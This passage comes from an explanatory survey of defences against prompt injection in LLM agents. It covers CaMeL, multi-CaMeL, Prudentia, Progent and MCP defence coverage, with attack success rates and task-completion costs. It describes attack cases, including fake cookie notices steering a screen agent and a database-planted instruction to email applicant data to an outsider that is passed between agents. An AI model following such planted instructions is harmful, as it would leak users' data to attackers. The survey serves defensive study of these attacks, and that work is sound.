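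Attackers can also exploit legitimate branches of a plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agents' plans included a step for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advert could send the agent to a malicious site. They call this branch steering.

### When one agent calls another

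CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the message as a trusted request and added the email.

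Multi-CaMeL, a successor to CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and data values. The receiving planner sees only the instruction. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data values keep their labels when they pass to the next agent. This extends control-flow integrity to the whole system if the agents form a hierarchy in which each agent has one caller. Multi-CaMeL has the same tracking gaps as CaMeL.

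The team tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its result can't be used to measure what the design adds. The team also used fixed attack texts and switched off the policies that protect data values.

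An MCP tool that uses a model is in a similar position to the notification agent. But a public server can't trust the labels a stranger's client puts on its data, so multi-CaMeL is better suited to agents under one organisation's control than to servers open to anyone.

### The cost in useful work

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The loss was larger on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that operate a screen kept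 at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. This would be a problem for the shop's refund procedure, because an assistant that can't take instructions from a wiki page is safe from the forged procedure but can't follow the genuine one either. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several kinds of defence on more changeable tasks and found that all those built on GPT-4o lost much of their usefulness.

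Checking a plan before it runs can avoid some wasted work. If a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks every path through the plan before it runs and reports what needs repair to the planner. Because the extension simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

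Labels can also reduce the number of human approvals. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Prudentia, an agent that asks a person only when the labels can't show that an action complies with policy. On the AgentDojo benchmark, using o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the user endorses a forged refund procedure, Prudentia treats every instruction in it as trusted, so endorsing a document requires more care than approving a single task.

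### Have attackers adapted to these designs?

Narisetty and colleagues note that most evidence for these systems comes from fixed attacks, which also made filters look strong. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attack was designed with Progent in mind. They tried only one attack template on one small model.

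*APPA* (2026) describes a labelling system for agents that use MCP and similar protocols. It reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64.2% to 91% of tasks completed. This result holds only for the policies tested. The paper's corresponding author is at a company, Archestra.

These designs should resist attackers who adapt better than a detector does, because rewording an attack doesn't change a permission or a correctly tracked label. The attacker has to find a permitted action that does harm, or a mistake in the policy or the tracking. Such mistakes exist, so the designs need to be tested with independent attacks, as filters have been.

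### Where MCP defences sit

Rostamzadeh and colleagues list 49 attacks on MCP systems and ask which of six layers could stop each one earliest, and which could serve as a fallback. The layers are the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registries that distribute servers. The paper then compares the attacks with 13 defence products and prototypes. "Coverage" here means that a defence is in a position to stop an attack, whether or not anyone has tested it.

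Eleven of the 13 address tool poisoning. Only one, Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, addresses interception of messages between client and server. None covers poisoned messages between agents or control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an agent from its intended steps. The best coverage of attacks on the host is 38%.

The percentages may be unreliable because the paper is inconsistent. Its text says only MCP-Gateway covers any network attacks, but its table lists two other products at 25% each. The paper also describes registries as poorly defended, yet reports that one product, ToolHive, covers every attack in that layer. The concentration on tool descriptions is a safer finding.

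An attack that none of these 13 products covers may still have a defence. Ordinary web encryption protects messages from interception, and CaMeL was built to prevent control-flow hijacking. The analysis also barely covers the shop's `run_query`, whose main remedies are a login and a different database account.

### What the firewall still adds

An AI firewall can block crude attacks before they reach a model, as PIGuard did with most of the fixed attacks in He and colleagues' tests. The model then has fewer attacks to resist, and staff have fewer successful ones to investigate.

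The firewall can also keep a log. Wiz recommends logging both the prompts that agents receive and the tools they run. A firewall's log is separate from the server, so an attacker who takes over the server can't easily erase it. But it contains only the traffic that passed through the firewall, so the operator still needs the agent's own log to find out what the agent did.

A firewall can probably also protect a server during repairs, which took months for Anthropic's Git server. The shop's operator could block every outside call to `run_query` with a rule that needs only the tool's name, while a developer sets up logins and the read-only account. A detector is more useful for a tool that must stay open during repairs, such as one that accepts customers' complaints, but the operator should assume that some attacks will get through and remove the tool's most dangerous permissions first.
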